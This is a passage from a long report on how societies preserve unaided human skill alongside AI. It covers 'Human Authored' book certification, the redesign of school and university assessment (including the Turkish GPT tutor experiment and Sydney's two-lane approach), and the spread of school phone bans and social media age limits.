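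Valuing effort is also different from valuing skill. A child's clumsy birthday card shows effort, and grandparents prefer it to a better-made one from a shop. To reward skill, an audience has to be able to tell good human work from bad and care about the difference.

### Human Authored

Writers' organisations have tried to build on the preference for human work by labelling it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, began letting its members put a "Human Authored" mark on their books in January 2025 and later opened the scheme to any author with a book published in the United States. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026) reports that authors outside the Guild must prove their identity and pay $10 a title. Every author signs a licence agreement promising that humans wrote the text.

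The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows authors to use AI to check spelling and grammar word by word, but not to rewrite whole sentences. They may also use it for very high-level brainstorming, though using it to develop characters or plot goes against the spirit of the Human Authored mark. The Guild doesn't check manuscripts, because it knows of no reliable test.

The Society of Authors launched a British counterpart in March 2026. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* says it is open only to the society's members and covers only text for now. Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026) reports on its progress. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November, according to Degen's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026).

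Librinova, a French self-publishing company, and Books By People, a British start-up, run commercial schemes that inspect the books themselves. The Straits Times' *Who wrote your book?* reports on both from the 2026 Frankfurt book fair, and Últimas Noticias' *Books by People* gives more detail on the British one.

| Scheme | How it checks | Uptake by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Identity check and signed agreement | About 6,500 titles |
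| Society of Authors | Signed declaration | Over 1,400 authors, more than 2,000 books |
| Librinova | Detection software, an interview, and an auditor who checks the book | About 200 works |
| Books By People | Declaration, software, early drafts and research material | Five publishers, with a first marked book due by the end of the year |

These are small numbers for the book trade. The Guild's scheme also seems to have slowed. It certified about 360 titles a month in its first 14 months (5,000 in total), but only about 210 a month in the next seven (about 1,500 in total), even though far more authors could now join. Early members may have registered all their old books at once, which would explain some of the slowdown.

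Friedman, a publishing journalist, writes in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that no study has shown certified books are worth more in the market, and that publishers don't seem eager to certify. The mark also doesn't measure ability, since a novel written by a person qualifies regardless of its quality.

Prizes could confer more prestige, since judges choose work for its quality. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association has banned generative AI from its Nebula Awards, according to Qazinform's *UK writers introduce ‘Human Authored’ label*. Friedman argues that the ban isn't a real policy unless the association enforces it with independent detection tools.

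### When a label is worth faking

A label gives people status only if those who lack the skill can't get it cheaply. Suppose the mark brings an author a benefit *b* in sales and reputation and costs a fee *f*. An author who secretly used AI pays the same fee but also has a probability *p* of getting caught and losing *L*. If everyone acts on money alone, honest authors will buy the mark and dishonest ones won't only if:

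*f* < *b* < *f* + *pL*

Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told Friedman that a fraudulent certificate could expose an author to liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the liability is $200,000 and one false claim in a hundred is discovered, the expected loss is $2,000, which would deter most authors. If one in 10,000 is discovered, the expected loss is $20. The Guild's fee adds at most $10, so anyone who expects to gain more than $30 from the mark has a reason to lie.

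Most authors are probably honest, as Rasenberger says, and wouldn't make this calculation. Friedman worries less about scammers than about real authors who use some AI and think it acceptable or don't admit it. After talking to small presses, she has a hunch that a quarter to a half of nonfiction works may contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. If so, the Guild's distinction may be hard to maintain.

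Detection software would raise the chance of getting caught, but it would also harm innocent people. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written books and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 100 out of 10,000 submitted books, the detector would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 99 human-written books. An accusation can do harm before anyone proves it. In September 2026, an anonymous account on X used detection websites to accuse the novelist Thelyson Orelien of using AI. He denies it, but France's top literary prize dropped him.

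An author may not know that AI was used on their book. The publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over allegations of AI use. Ballard denied using AI herself but said an acquaintance she had hired to edit the novel had used it. The novelist Bartz points out in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* that the book could in theory have carried the Guild's mark.

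The social penalty has a similar weakness, because it falls on people who admit to using AI. Someone who hides it keeps the time saved and the credit. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) notes that freelancers have a particular reason to hide it, since their next job depends on public reviews. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Others would disclose it if they could explain how little they had used AI, but feared they would lose all the credit if the work just carried a simple label.

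People who say they barely use AI may not be believed. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to punish others for using AI, and they punished heavier use more. They punished people who reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could observe. If this holds more widely, honest workers can't gain much status just by saying they did the work themselves.

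### Letting people watch

The surest way to prove a skill is to use it in front of others. A musician who plays live or a lawyer who answers a judge's questions shows what they can do without help, as long as nobody is secretly feeding them answers. Chess organisers have to search players for phones to prevent this. But a live performance shows only what someone can do in an hour or two, so it can't prove skills that take much longer to use, such as writing a novel.

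Supervised work can last longer and test more ordinary skills. An employer could ask a job applicant to draft a contract under supervision without AI, as in a school exam. The room and the supervisor cost money, so employers would probably do this only for skills they need. The test also can't show whether applicants will keep working without AI once hired.

For long projects, authors can keep a record of the process. Books By People looks at early drafts and research, and Librinova interviews authors, who can explain choices that someone who hadn't written the book might struggle to explain. Records are easier to fake than performances, because a chatbot can write rough drafts too. A software developer who replied to Friedman's article proposes recording the writing as it happens. But someone could still retype a chatbot's text from another screen, and honest authors would have to accept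 a good deal of surveillance.

People who have worked together for years need fewer labels, because they already know what their colleagues can do without AI. Prestige for unaided skill is therefore most likely to last in small professions and teams, where people can also judge how good the work is.

### The price of prestige

Prestige needs no legislation, and people are free to ignore it. It can also spread quickly. Writers' groups in three countries adopted similar marks in less than two years, without waiting for their governments to require labels on AI-generated books.

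But if human work costs more, richer customers will buy most of it, as they do with mechanical watches. Similarly, an established novelist may be able to spend three years on a book, while a freelancer who refuses to use AI may lose work to someone faster. Kim and colleagues also found that people who doubted that workers deserved full credit were less inclined to lower their pay when a contract made pay cuts less acceptable, so the penalty could fall hardest on workers with the least protection.

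Stigma may also add to existing prejudice. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and older engineers, but Reif and colleagues found no difference by age or gender, perhaps because their participants judged short descriptions of imaginary employees. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that disabled and neurodivergent workers, whom others often assume to be less competent, may turn to AI to protect themselves from that judgement. If colleagues then think less of them for using it, they are judged badly whether or not they use AI. A blind student like Hannah Alice Simon, who uses ChatGPT to make mathematical problems readable, would have to explain her disability to avoid looking lazy.

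An honour for unaided work needn't shame everyone else. *Struggle Premium* cites research in which people valued human art more highly without devaluing AI art. Entering a competition or applying for a mark is also voluntary. But any honour needs a boundary, which will exclude some people with real skill. A novelist writing in a second language who has AI rewrite her sentences can't use the Guild's mark, even if she invented every character and scene. The Guild could create a second mark for books like hers, but authors who had relied on AI for much more could then claim it.

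## Schools and universities after generative AI

Schools are the one institution that already makes almost everyone practise skills a machine could supply. Pupils do sums that a calculator would do faster, learn French although their phones can translate it, and write essays that nobody will read for information. This work is compulsory, unlike the "Human Authored" mark, which authors can choose whether to use. Schools also teach their pupils for ten years or more, while a cultural movement of the kind Russell wants would have to find recruits. If self-government needs most adults to have some judgement of their own, schools are especially important because no other institution reaches as many future voters.

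Chatbots disrupt this arrangement because pupils do so much of the practice out of a teacher's sight. Even a school that locks phones away for the day can't supervise an evening's homework. Teachers used to infer from a finished essay, usually correctly, that the pupil had done the thinking.

### Why do by hand what a machine can do?

Wilhelm von Humboldt, who reformed Prussian education in 1809 and 1810, thought the purpose of education was *Bildung*, or self-formation, in which people develop their own powers into a whole by working on something outside themselves. He wanted everyone to have a general education before training for a trade, and remarked that learning Greek need be no more useless to a carpenter than making tables is to a scholar. On this view, a pupil's translation matters mainly because translating develops the pupil's abilities. A pupil who has a machine do the translation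 learns nothing from it, even if the result is better.

Advocates of learning by doing usually cite the American philosopher John Dewey. At his experimental school in Chicago in the 1890s, children picked cotton fibres from the seeds by hand and got less than an ounce in half an hour. The cotton gin had done this job for a century, but Dewey wanted the children to find out for themselves why their ancestors had worn wool. That purpose justifies slow work only for as long as it teaches something.

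An older ideal is that education should prepare people for citizenship. Boyd describes an "emancipatory education" meant to create free citizens committed to independent thought, and he takes Frederick Douglass as its spokesman. This ideal prioritizes reading, arguing and weighing evidence, whereas Humboldt's would justify almost any demanding study.

These ideals differ, but under all of them finished homework has little value in itself. Schools and universities still award marks for it, so a student who hands in a chatbot's essay is responding sensibly to the incentives.

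### Desirable difficulties

Psychologists have a more practical reason to make pupils do the work themselves. In 1994 Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down during practice but help them remember or apply the material later. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and trying to recall an answer before looking it up.

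In an experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006), students read a short passage and then either read it again, which was easier, or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, those who had reread it recalled more than the others (81% against 75%), but a week later they recalled less (42% against 56%).

Difficulty helps pupils learn only when they can manage it and it exercises the skill being taught. A pupil who knows no algebra learns little from staring at an equation, and bad handwriting in a textbook teaches nothing. A chatbot can remove a useless obstacle, such as an unclear explanation, but it can also remove the pupil's own attempt to solve the problem. Both make the work feel easier, so pupils may find it hard to tell which has happened.

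### The Turkish experiment

The clearest test of how a chatbot affects practice took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reported on nearly a thousand pupils, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. A teacher went over a topic the class had already covered, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways:

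- with their textbook and notes only;
- with GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4;
- with GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, along with instructions to give hints and not answers.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports scores out of one. The table shows them out of 100, adjusted for differences between pupils and classes.

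| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised pupils' practice scores by 48%, but the same pupils then did 17% worse in the exam than pupils who had never used AI. The gap was about 5 points out of 100, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 10 points.

The pupils' most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the same request, so its errors might have misled pupils. But its users' exam scores were not clearly lower on questions that matched the problems where it most often reasoned badly. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly relied on it instead of thinking the problems through. If so, newer models could be worse for learning, because they get school mathematics right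 far more often and give pupils less reason to check.

GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but its users did neither measurably better nor worse in the exam than pupils who had practised with a textbook. It is sometimes cited as proof that a well-designed chatbot teaches better, but the exam results don't show that. Pupils with GPT Tutor nevertheless thought they had done significantly better, and those with GPT Base didn't realise that they had done worse.

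The pupils took the exam at the end of the same session, so the study shows that they failed to learn something, not that they lost a skill they already had. They all attended one school, and nobody tested them months later. A later experiment found a similar effect in adult programmers learning an unfamiliar tool.

### AI that helps without answering

Some experiments find that AI helps people learn, usually by giving hints. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people learning algebra or statistics to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints. This result may look better than the Turkish one partly because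 the Turkish control group had a textbook and notes.

gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* describes a randomised trial of an AI tutor that chose problems to suit each pupil. A gain of that size would move an average pupil ahead of about 56% of the comparison group, which is worth having if the tutor is cheap. AI can also help the teacher instead of the pupil. In a trial that *LLM Support for Tutors* summarises, 66% of pupils passed their lesson tests when their human tutors had suggestions from GPT-4, against 62% otherwise. The suggestions cost about $20 per tutor a year, but the pupils did no better in their end-of-year exams.

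Results from 2026 depend heavily on how people used the AI. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, an AI mentor that could ask about strategy but couldn't supply answers helped disadvantaged students manage their own studying. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers who prepared with AI felt more positive about the course but designed worse lessons than those who prepared by reading. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical review of many studies, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, which suggests that a stronger model won't by itself improve learning.

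An AI tutor must also be better than what it replaces. No More Marking, an education company, points out that textbooks and older tutoring software contain almost no errors, and that most children need the structure of a classroom to keep working. The Turkish researchers had two adults in every room to stop pupils from opening other applications. Without that supervision, a tutor that withholds answers protects learning only if the pupil wants to learn.

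That problem is pressing because AI is already part of ordinary schooling. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* cites the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* as finding that generative AI is used in formal teaching across the organisation's mostly rich member countries. According to Assodigitale's *ANU accusata di risposta “isterica” all’uso dell’IA per barare*, 78.9% of Australian secondary and tertiary students use generative AI.

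### Rules that nobody can enforce

The easiest response is to ask students to be honest. An honour statement may work in a close community such as the Honors College at Tulsa, where students already cared about doing the work themselves. Evidence that pledges work elsewhere is weak. A famous 2012 paper claimed that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom, but its authors couldn't reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of evidence that some of the data were fabricated.

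Many universities tell students how much AI they may use on each task. The Gryphon's *University of Leeds publishes guidance on use of AI in assessments* (2023) describes a typical traffic-light system. Students may not use AI in red tasks, which include in-person exams, class tests and oral exams. In amber tasks, they may use it for specified purposes, such as structuring a text or debugging code. In green tasks, AI is a primary tool.

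Most red tasks already take place in front of a teacher, so the label adds little. Amber tasks are the difficulty, because a student who may ask a chatbot to structure an essay can just as easily ask it to write the essay. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* that allowing any AI use on a task usually amounts to allowing it for the whole task. Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), commissioned their guide.

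Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, explain why universities' traffic-light schemes for AI use disappoint. They call a change to assessment discursive if it relies only on instructions that students are free to ignore, such as a ban on AI in a take-home essay. A structural change alters how the task itself works, for example by adding a conversation in which the student has to explain the essay. Real traffic lights are backed by cameras, police and fines. The university version has no such enforcement, and Corbin and colleagues say it creates an "enforcement illusion".

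Appeals to honesty, unlike structural measures, can leave honest students worse off, which makes honesty a collective action problem. In research for England's regulator, the Office for Students, students said that classmates who spent a few minutes with AI got marks similar to those of students who had done the work themselves. Many thought they would be at a disadvantage without AI, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

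AI detectors could help enforce the rules if they were reliable. The Office for Students considers them too unreliable to justify penalties, and Lodge and colleagues call detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible". AcademicJobs' *AI Cheating Crackdown Australian Universities* reports that Australian Catholic University had abandoned its detector by March 2025 after false positives. Detection may also be unfair, because students who can pay for the newest model or know how to rework its output are harder to catch.

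### Back to the exam hall

Supervision solves most of this problem. The Russian-language news site Holod (2025), citing the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reports that the university's modern languages faculty voted to return to closed, handwritten final exams from 2026. Staff worried about AI use in online exams and false accusations from detectors. A student representative objected that the change could reduce knowledge to memorisation and was unfair to students already preparing for a different kind of exam.

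Oral exams are better at revealing whether students understand what they submitted, because the examiner can ask why they made a particular choice, but they take a lot of staff time. A Cornell engineering course with 70 students requires each to defend their work for 20 minutes, according to AllMind, a news aggregator. This adds up to more than 23 hours of examining, not counting breaks or written comments. At that rate, a first-year course with 1,000 students would need over 330 hours. New York University's business school has tried an AI examiner with a cloned voice, which saves labour, though some students found their exchanges with it uneven.

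At the University of Queensland, staff scheduled oral exams at night and on weekends, which drew complaints. Assodigitale also reports that an academic at the Australian National University fears a general return to campus exams would undo progress for disabled students and those who care for relatives. Extra time, a keyboard or a choice of format can help, but each adjustment needs a room and a supervisor. The problem is harder for fully online courses, since many of their students enrolled because they couldn't attend in person.

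Schools whose qualifications already depend on exams have less to change. Pupils in England take GCSEs at 16, and most of the marks come from supervised exams. Where coursework remains, pupils who submit a chatbot's work as their own commit malpractice under the rules of the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main British exam boards, but teachers still have to judge whether a pupil has done so.

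### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney has tried to supervise the assessments that matter most and drop AI restrictions it cannot enforce on the rest. Under its "two-lane approach", students do secure (Lane 1) tasks in person under supervision, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI. In open (Lane 2) tasks, teachers may not forbid or restrict AI.

*The Sydney Assessment Framework* shows why the University of Sydney can't simply supervise every assessment. In 2024 its courses set around 30,000 assessments, of which about 1,900 were formal exams and 460 were tests during the semester, together only 8% of the total. Staff also supervise some tasks in class, but securing every assessment would still require several times as much invigilation, including checks for smart glasses and earpieces. Sydney therefore wants secure tasks at a few important points in each degree to show that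 students have learned what the degree promises.

The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* says that students may choose to let AI do all their open work, but that they should then fail the secure assessments. This changes students' incentives without any need to catch cheats. However, the penalty can come a year or more after the open work. The Turkish pupils did not realise that their easy practice was hurting them, and some students will discover the problem only when they fail. Sydney expects teachers to guide students towards uses of AI that help them learn, so Lane 2 still relies on persuasion day to day.

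Regular feedback could make the approach fairer. A short supervised quiz in the third week, worth few or no marks, would show students whether they can work alone, early enough for them to change how they study. The quiz would also be a desirable difficulty, since recalling material helps people remember it.

| Response | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Honour statements and traffic lights | Instructions | Students can ignore them |
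| Detectors | Risk of getting caught | False accusations and missed cases |
| Handwritten exams | Conditions of the task | Access, and a narrow range of skills |
| Oral exams | The task and its conditions | Staff time and anxiety |
| Two lanes | Which tasks have to prove skill | Open practice still depends on motivation |

Other universities have adopted similar systems. The University of New England in Australia began dividing its tasks into secure and open ones in 2026. The University of Tasmania will have auditors from Proudly Human, a company that certifies human work, check the balance once or twice a year, according to UA.News' *University of Tasmania to strengthen assessment oversight due to AI*.

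In TEQSA's guide, Lodge and colleagues set out three options without requiring any one of them: secure tasks at chosen points across a degree, a secure task in every unit, or a mixture. A secure task in every unit is quick to introduce but requires a lot of supervision. Planning across the degree needs fewer secure tasks, but academics have to coordinate them, which is difficult when students can combine many subjects. The guide isn't binding, but TEQSA's *TAFE Talks* (2025) announced that the agency would increasingly consider how institutions manage AI when it registers them and accredits their courses. In England, universities that can't show their assessments withstand AI could breach their registration conditions, according to UA.News' *England’s regulator calls for return to in-person exams due to AI*.

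Such redesign is slow. Carrigan (2026), a blogger who sympathises with Corbin and colleagues, fears that trust in qualifications could collapse before under-funded universities finish it. If he is right, discursive rules may be worth keeping for a while, as long as nobody relies on them to make assessments secure.

### What happened with calculators

Schools had a similar argument in the 1970s, when cheap calculators arrived and many parents and teachers expected pupils' arithmetic to get worse. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally did as well or better with pencil and paper. But in fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies also found no overall harm, and pupils gained most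 when they used calculators in both lessons and tests.

The reassuring results came mostly from classrooms where teachers still taught the underlying mathematics. They don't show what happens to children who use calculators from the start, and the fourth-grade finding suggests that learning the mathematics first may matter.

Exam boards then found a compromise that made the question less important. GCSE mathematics has three equally weighted papers, and pupils may use a calculator in two of them. Teachers therefore have a reason to teach sensible calculator use as well as mental and written methods, and nobody has to find out how a pupil did the homework. Sydney's secure tasks are similar, with AI forbidden in some and allowed in others.

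This settled much of the dispute, but people still disagree about where to draw the line. England removed calculators from national tests for 11-year-olds in 2014, while the American SAT, a university entrance test, dropped its no-calculator section when it moved to computers. The compromise also did not save every skill. Hardly any school now teaches pupils to extract square roots by hand, because no exam requires it and few people miss it.

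A calculator leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate. To find how much paint a room needs, a pupil must still work out which walls to measure and what to multiply. A chatbot can answer the whole question from a photograph. Arithmetic can also be tested in a short exam, but a long essay or research project can't, so a supervised paper protects less of what universities want to teach. Mixed papers remain the best model available, but for writing they would need longer supervised sessions, with time to plan and revise.

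### Unaided skill or work with AI?

Even with better exams, schools and universities still have to decide what students should be able to do. Those who would put AI at the centre argue that graduates will use it anyway. Sydney notes that law practices, media companies and banks already want people who can use AI, and that architects use image generators to explore ideas. An architecture student might therefore learn more from defending an AI-assisted design to a client than from drawing everything alone. Sydney suggests that universities may need to reconsider what they want students to learn.

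People who want to protect unaided work don't necessarily want to keep AI out of schools and universities. Will Bateman, a law professor at the Australian National University, supports secure assessment but not a general return to exam halls. He warns that if universities let rigour erode, Australia will be "shipping our national intellectual capability to companies in California and China". Boyd writes that if a computer is a bicycle for the mind, AI is an electric bike, which can take its rider farther or let them coast.

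Both supporters and critics of AI in education can cite Dewey's idea of learning by doing. A student who builds a program with AI, tests it and sees it fail is doing this, perhaps more than one who completes a worksheet. But if the AI also finds and repairs the fault, the student does little. Humboldt is harder to cite in support of using AI, since he valued study chiefly for how it formed the student.

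The strongest practical argument for unaided practice is that students need it to learn the skills that advocates of AI most want to teach. Sydney says that students need disciplinary knowledge to choose a tool and evaluate its output, and the Turkish pupils didn't acquire that knowledge when AI did their exercises. This supports learning to work alone before working with AI, at least in subjects where each step builds on earlier ones, but it doesn't show that a final-year architecture student should keep drawing by hand.

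If unaided skill matters only for checking machines, exams in which students find the errors in AI-written work should be enough. The Office for Students lists editing such material among the options. People who believe that composing an argument forms the mind will want students to keep writing even if machines stop making mistakes. Experiments can't show which aim is better, but schools can fit both into twelve years more easily than universities can into a single course.

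### After the exam

An exam can make people acquire a skill without making them keep it, as when students cram. Lodge (2025) warns in *From Compass to Map* that a return to exams may assure learning but fail to promote it "in a way that makes it stick".

Long-term studies suggest that the years before the exam matter a great deal. In 1991 Harry Bahrick and Lynda Hall tested more than 1,700 people on algebra they had learned up to 50 years earlier. People who had gone on to calculus or beyond at college remembered most of it half a century later, with little further practice. Those who had done just as well at school but took no college mathematics eventually scored close to chance. People who choose more mathematics may like it better or use it more, so the courses may not explain the whole difference. The result still fits the evidence for spaced practice, because an advanced course makes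 students use algebra repeatedly for years.

A university that wants its students to keep their ability to write should require some supervised writing every year and have later courses use that skill, instead of testing it once at graduation. The University of Sydney's plan to spread secure assessments through each degree is promising for this reason. But if students aren't taught writing between the tests, an annual essay exam could become as unpopular as the old presidential fitness test.

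Bahrick and Hall's volunteers had calculators for much of their lives, but nothing that would do all of their reasoning. Nobody knows how well people will retain school skills over 30 years in which a chatbot is always available. Pupils who learn to write under supervision will at least have acquired the skill, and if they forget it, relearning it is usually quicker than learning it for the first time. Whether they keep using the skill will depend less on their exams than on what their employers ask of them and what they enjoy.

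## Phone-free schools and the change in norms about children's phones

Many schools have kept phones out of lessons in the past few years, though schools struggle to keep chatbots out of homework. In June 2023, fewer than a quarter of countries had a national ban on phones in schools. By March 2026, 114 education systems, or 58% of countries, had one, according to UNESCO figures in Business Today's *Not just distraction* (2026).

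Phone bans deal with distraction, not with delegation to AI. But people who wanted to reduce children's access to phones faced the problem of how to start a norm when the first people to follow it lose out, which Russell leaves unsolved.

### How the bans spread

France passed a law in 2018 that banned phones in schools for pupils up to about 15, and Israel and Turkey introduced bans too. New York City had gone the other way in March 2015, when it ended a ten-year ban on phones in school buildings. Its mayor argued that this could reduce inequality. In 2025, New York State required schools to keep phones away from pupils all day.

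UNESCO began counting national bans on phones in schools in 2023. Teacher magazine's *UNESCO calls for smartphone ban in schools* (2023) presented that year's UNESCO education report as a call for a ban. GEM Report's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025), by the team that produced the report, describes the report's message more cautiously, saying that schools should use technology, including smartphones, only when it supports learning. The team counted 60 education systems with bans at the end of 2023 and 79 a year later.

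The best-known advocate is Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. In *The Anxious Generation*, published in March 2024, he argues that smartphones and social media displaced free play in the early 2010s and caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression. He proposes four norms: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and more independence and unsupervised play. He presents them as a way out of a collective action problem. A twelve-year-old whose parents refuse her a phone may be the only one in her class without one, but she won't be if ten families refuse together.

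Some parents use pledges to delay smartphones together. The American pledge Wait Until 8th, which began in 2017, takes effect only once ten families in a school grade have signed, so no family has to go first. Smartphone Free Childhood, a British campaign that started as a WhatsApp group in February 2024, asks parents to wait until their children are about 14. Signing doesn't show that a family kept its pledge, though, and the parents who sign may already have been the strictest.

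Haidt's book sped up a movement that already existed. In May 2023, ten months before the book appeared, Florida became the first American state to restrict phones in schools. By 5 May 2026, 22 states and the District of Columbia had "bell-to-bell" laws, which cover the whole school day, and another 19 states had looser ones, according to *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?* (Figlio and Özek, 2026). Republicans and Democrats both backed the laws. Support among American adults for banning phones in class also rose, from 68% in autumn 2024 to 74% the following summer, in surveys by the Pew Research Center.

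Phone bans are looser in practice than the laws suggest. In a survey cited by Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025), two-thirds of American principals said their school had a bell-to-bell ban. When Gallup asked middle and high school pupils in February 2026, only 39% said the same. Part of the gap may exist because the survey of principals included elementary schools, but pupils may also know better than principals which rules are enforced.

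In England, schools acted before the government did. Of the 1,341 secondary schools eligible for Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues' (2025) study, *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing*, 1,245 already barred pupils from using phones for fun during the day. Recruitment for the study had finished by March 2023, but the government did not issue guidance that schools should prohibit phones all day, including at breaks, until February 2024. Weiss and Bonell (2025), in *Smartphone use and mental health*, note that this guidance had no legal force. In January 2026 ministers said inspectors would start checking schools' phone policies.

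Since January 2025, a national law in Brazil has barred pupils in public and private schools from using phones in lessons and at breaks, with exceptions for teaching, health, disability and emergencies. In August 2025, South Korea's parliament passed a law that covers only lessons, and it took effect in March 2026. Some Korean parents were unhappy with restrictions. Harvard International Review's *A Hindrance that Helps* cites the leader of a national parents' association, who warned that losing contact during the day could make children and parents anxious.

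### What students would pay to lose TikTok

If so many people are uneasy about phones and social media, why don't they just stop using them? Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested one answer by offering American college students real money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They asked about leaving alone, and then about leaving along with other students on the same campus. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* gives the average answers of TikTok users:

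| Situation | Average answer |
|---|---|
| The student leaves and the others stay | Wants $55 |
| The student leaves after others on campus have left | Wants $39 |
| The student and the others all leave together | Would pay $24 |

Economists usually measure a product's value by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, TikTok made the average user $55 better off. But part of that $55 is compensation for being left out, which users would experience only because other students use TikTok.

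Compared with the present situation, in which everyone is on TikTok, the average user would be $55 worse off as the only one to leave and $24 better off if everyone left. A student who stays off TikTok while the others use it is therefore $79 worse off than if none of them used it. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressed to use something they would prefer didn't exist. They identify fear of missing out as a key reason.

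Even after others had left TikTok, the average user still wanted to be paid $39 to stay off. So the average student does better by using TikTok whatever the others do, but would prefer that they all left. This is a collective action problem in the strict sense, and students who pledged to leave together would be tempted to go back. One likely reason is that other students on campus make only a tiny share of the videos on TikTok, so a student who went back would still find plenty to watch.

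These are averages, and the students were divided. In an earlier version of the results, 64% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave, compared with 48% of Instagram users. Half of the TikTok users would have left on their own for $30 or less, but the average was $55 because a minority wanted much more. The students were also adults, and they were considering only a single month. Few people have had to decide what an app's disappearance is worth to them, so the answers to that question are probably less reliable than the others.

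### Australia's minimum age

A school can collect phones at the gate, but it can't stop pupils from using social media at home. Australia has tried to do so with a law that Newport wants Congress to copy. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. A platform that fails can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. The law is suited to the problem that Bursztyn and colleagues describe because it is meant to remove everyone of the same age at once, so that no child has to quit first.

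In January 2026, Australia's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accounted for more than half a million. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many must have had several accounts, and some accounts may have been dormant. The companies acted on a large scale, but the figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because a child can open a new account with a false age, borrow a parent's or watch YouTube without logging in. Journalists soon found teenagers who had got past the age checks.

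Researchers could test this better by asking the same children about their use before and after the law, and checking whether their friends had left too. If most of a child's friends find a way back, she is left out and feels pressure to join them again.

### Is Haidt right about the harm?

Haidt's critics mostly accept that teenagers' mental health has got worse in several countries, but they dispute his explanation. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, wrote that she and hundreds of other researchers had looked for large effects of social media, and that their results were a mix of no effects, small effects and conflicting ones. Teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time online, which would produce a correlation between social media use and poor mental health even if social media weren't the cause. Weiss and Bonell likewise find little causal evidence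 that cutting time on social media improves mental health.

Some causal evidence supports Haidt. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported slightly higher wellbeing (0.09 standard deviations). In another study, students' mental health and academic performance got worse as Facebook spread from one American college to the next. But these studies concern adults and college students, and early Facebook was very different from what a thirteen-year-old sees on a phone today.

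Haidt can also reply that experiments on individuals miss most of the benefit. A teenager who quits social media alone is cut off from friends who still use it, so she may feel no better, though she would if they all quit. The TikTok experiment makes this plausible. But this reply also makes his theory harder to test, since a disappointing result from an individual trial no longer counts for much against it. The critics are right that nobody has shown phones to be the main cause of the rise in teenage depression. Schools can justify a ban without settling that question if it reduces distraction in lessons.

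### What the bans changed

Governments restricted phones in schools before they knew whether doing so would help. In October 2025 the economist David Figlio told Chalkbeat that "the available evidence is largely people's hunches". There is now much better evidence, from studies with quite different designs.

Goodyear and colleagues compared pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 English schools that restricted phones with pupils at 10 that allowed them at some times or in some places, 1,227 pupils in all. Figlio and Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, studied a ban in one of the ten largest school districts in the United States. Because the ban covered the whole district, they compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily with schools where they hadn't, expecting the ban to matter more in the first group.

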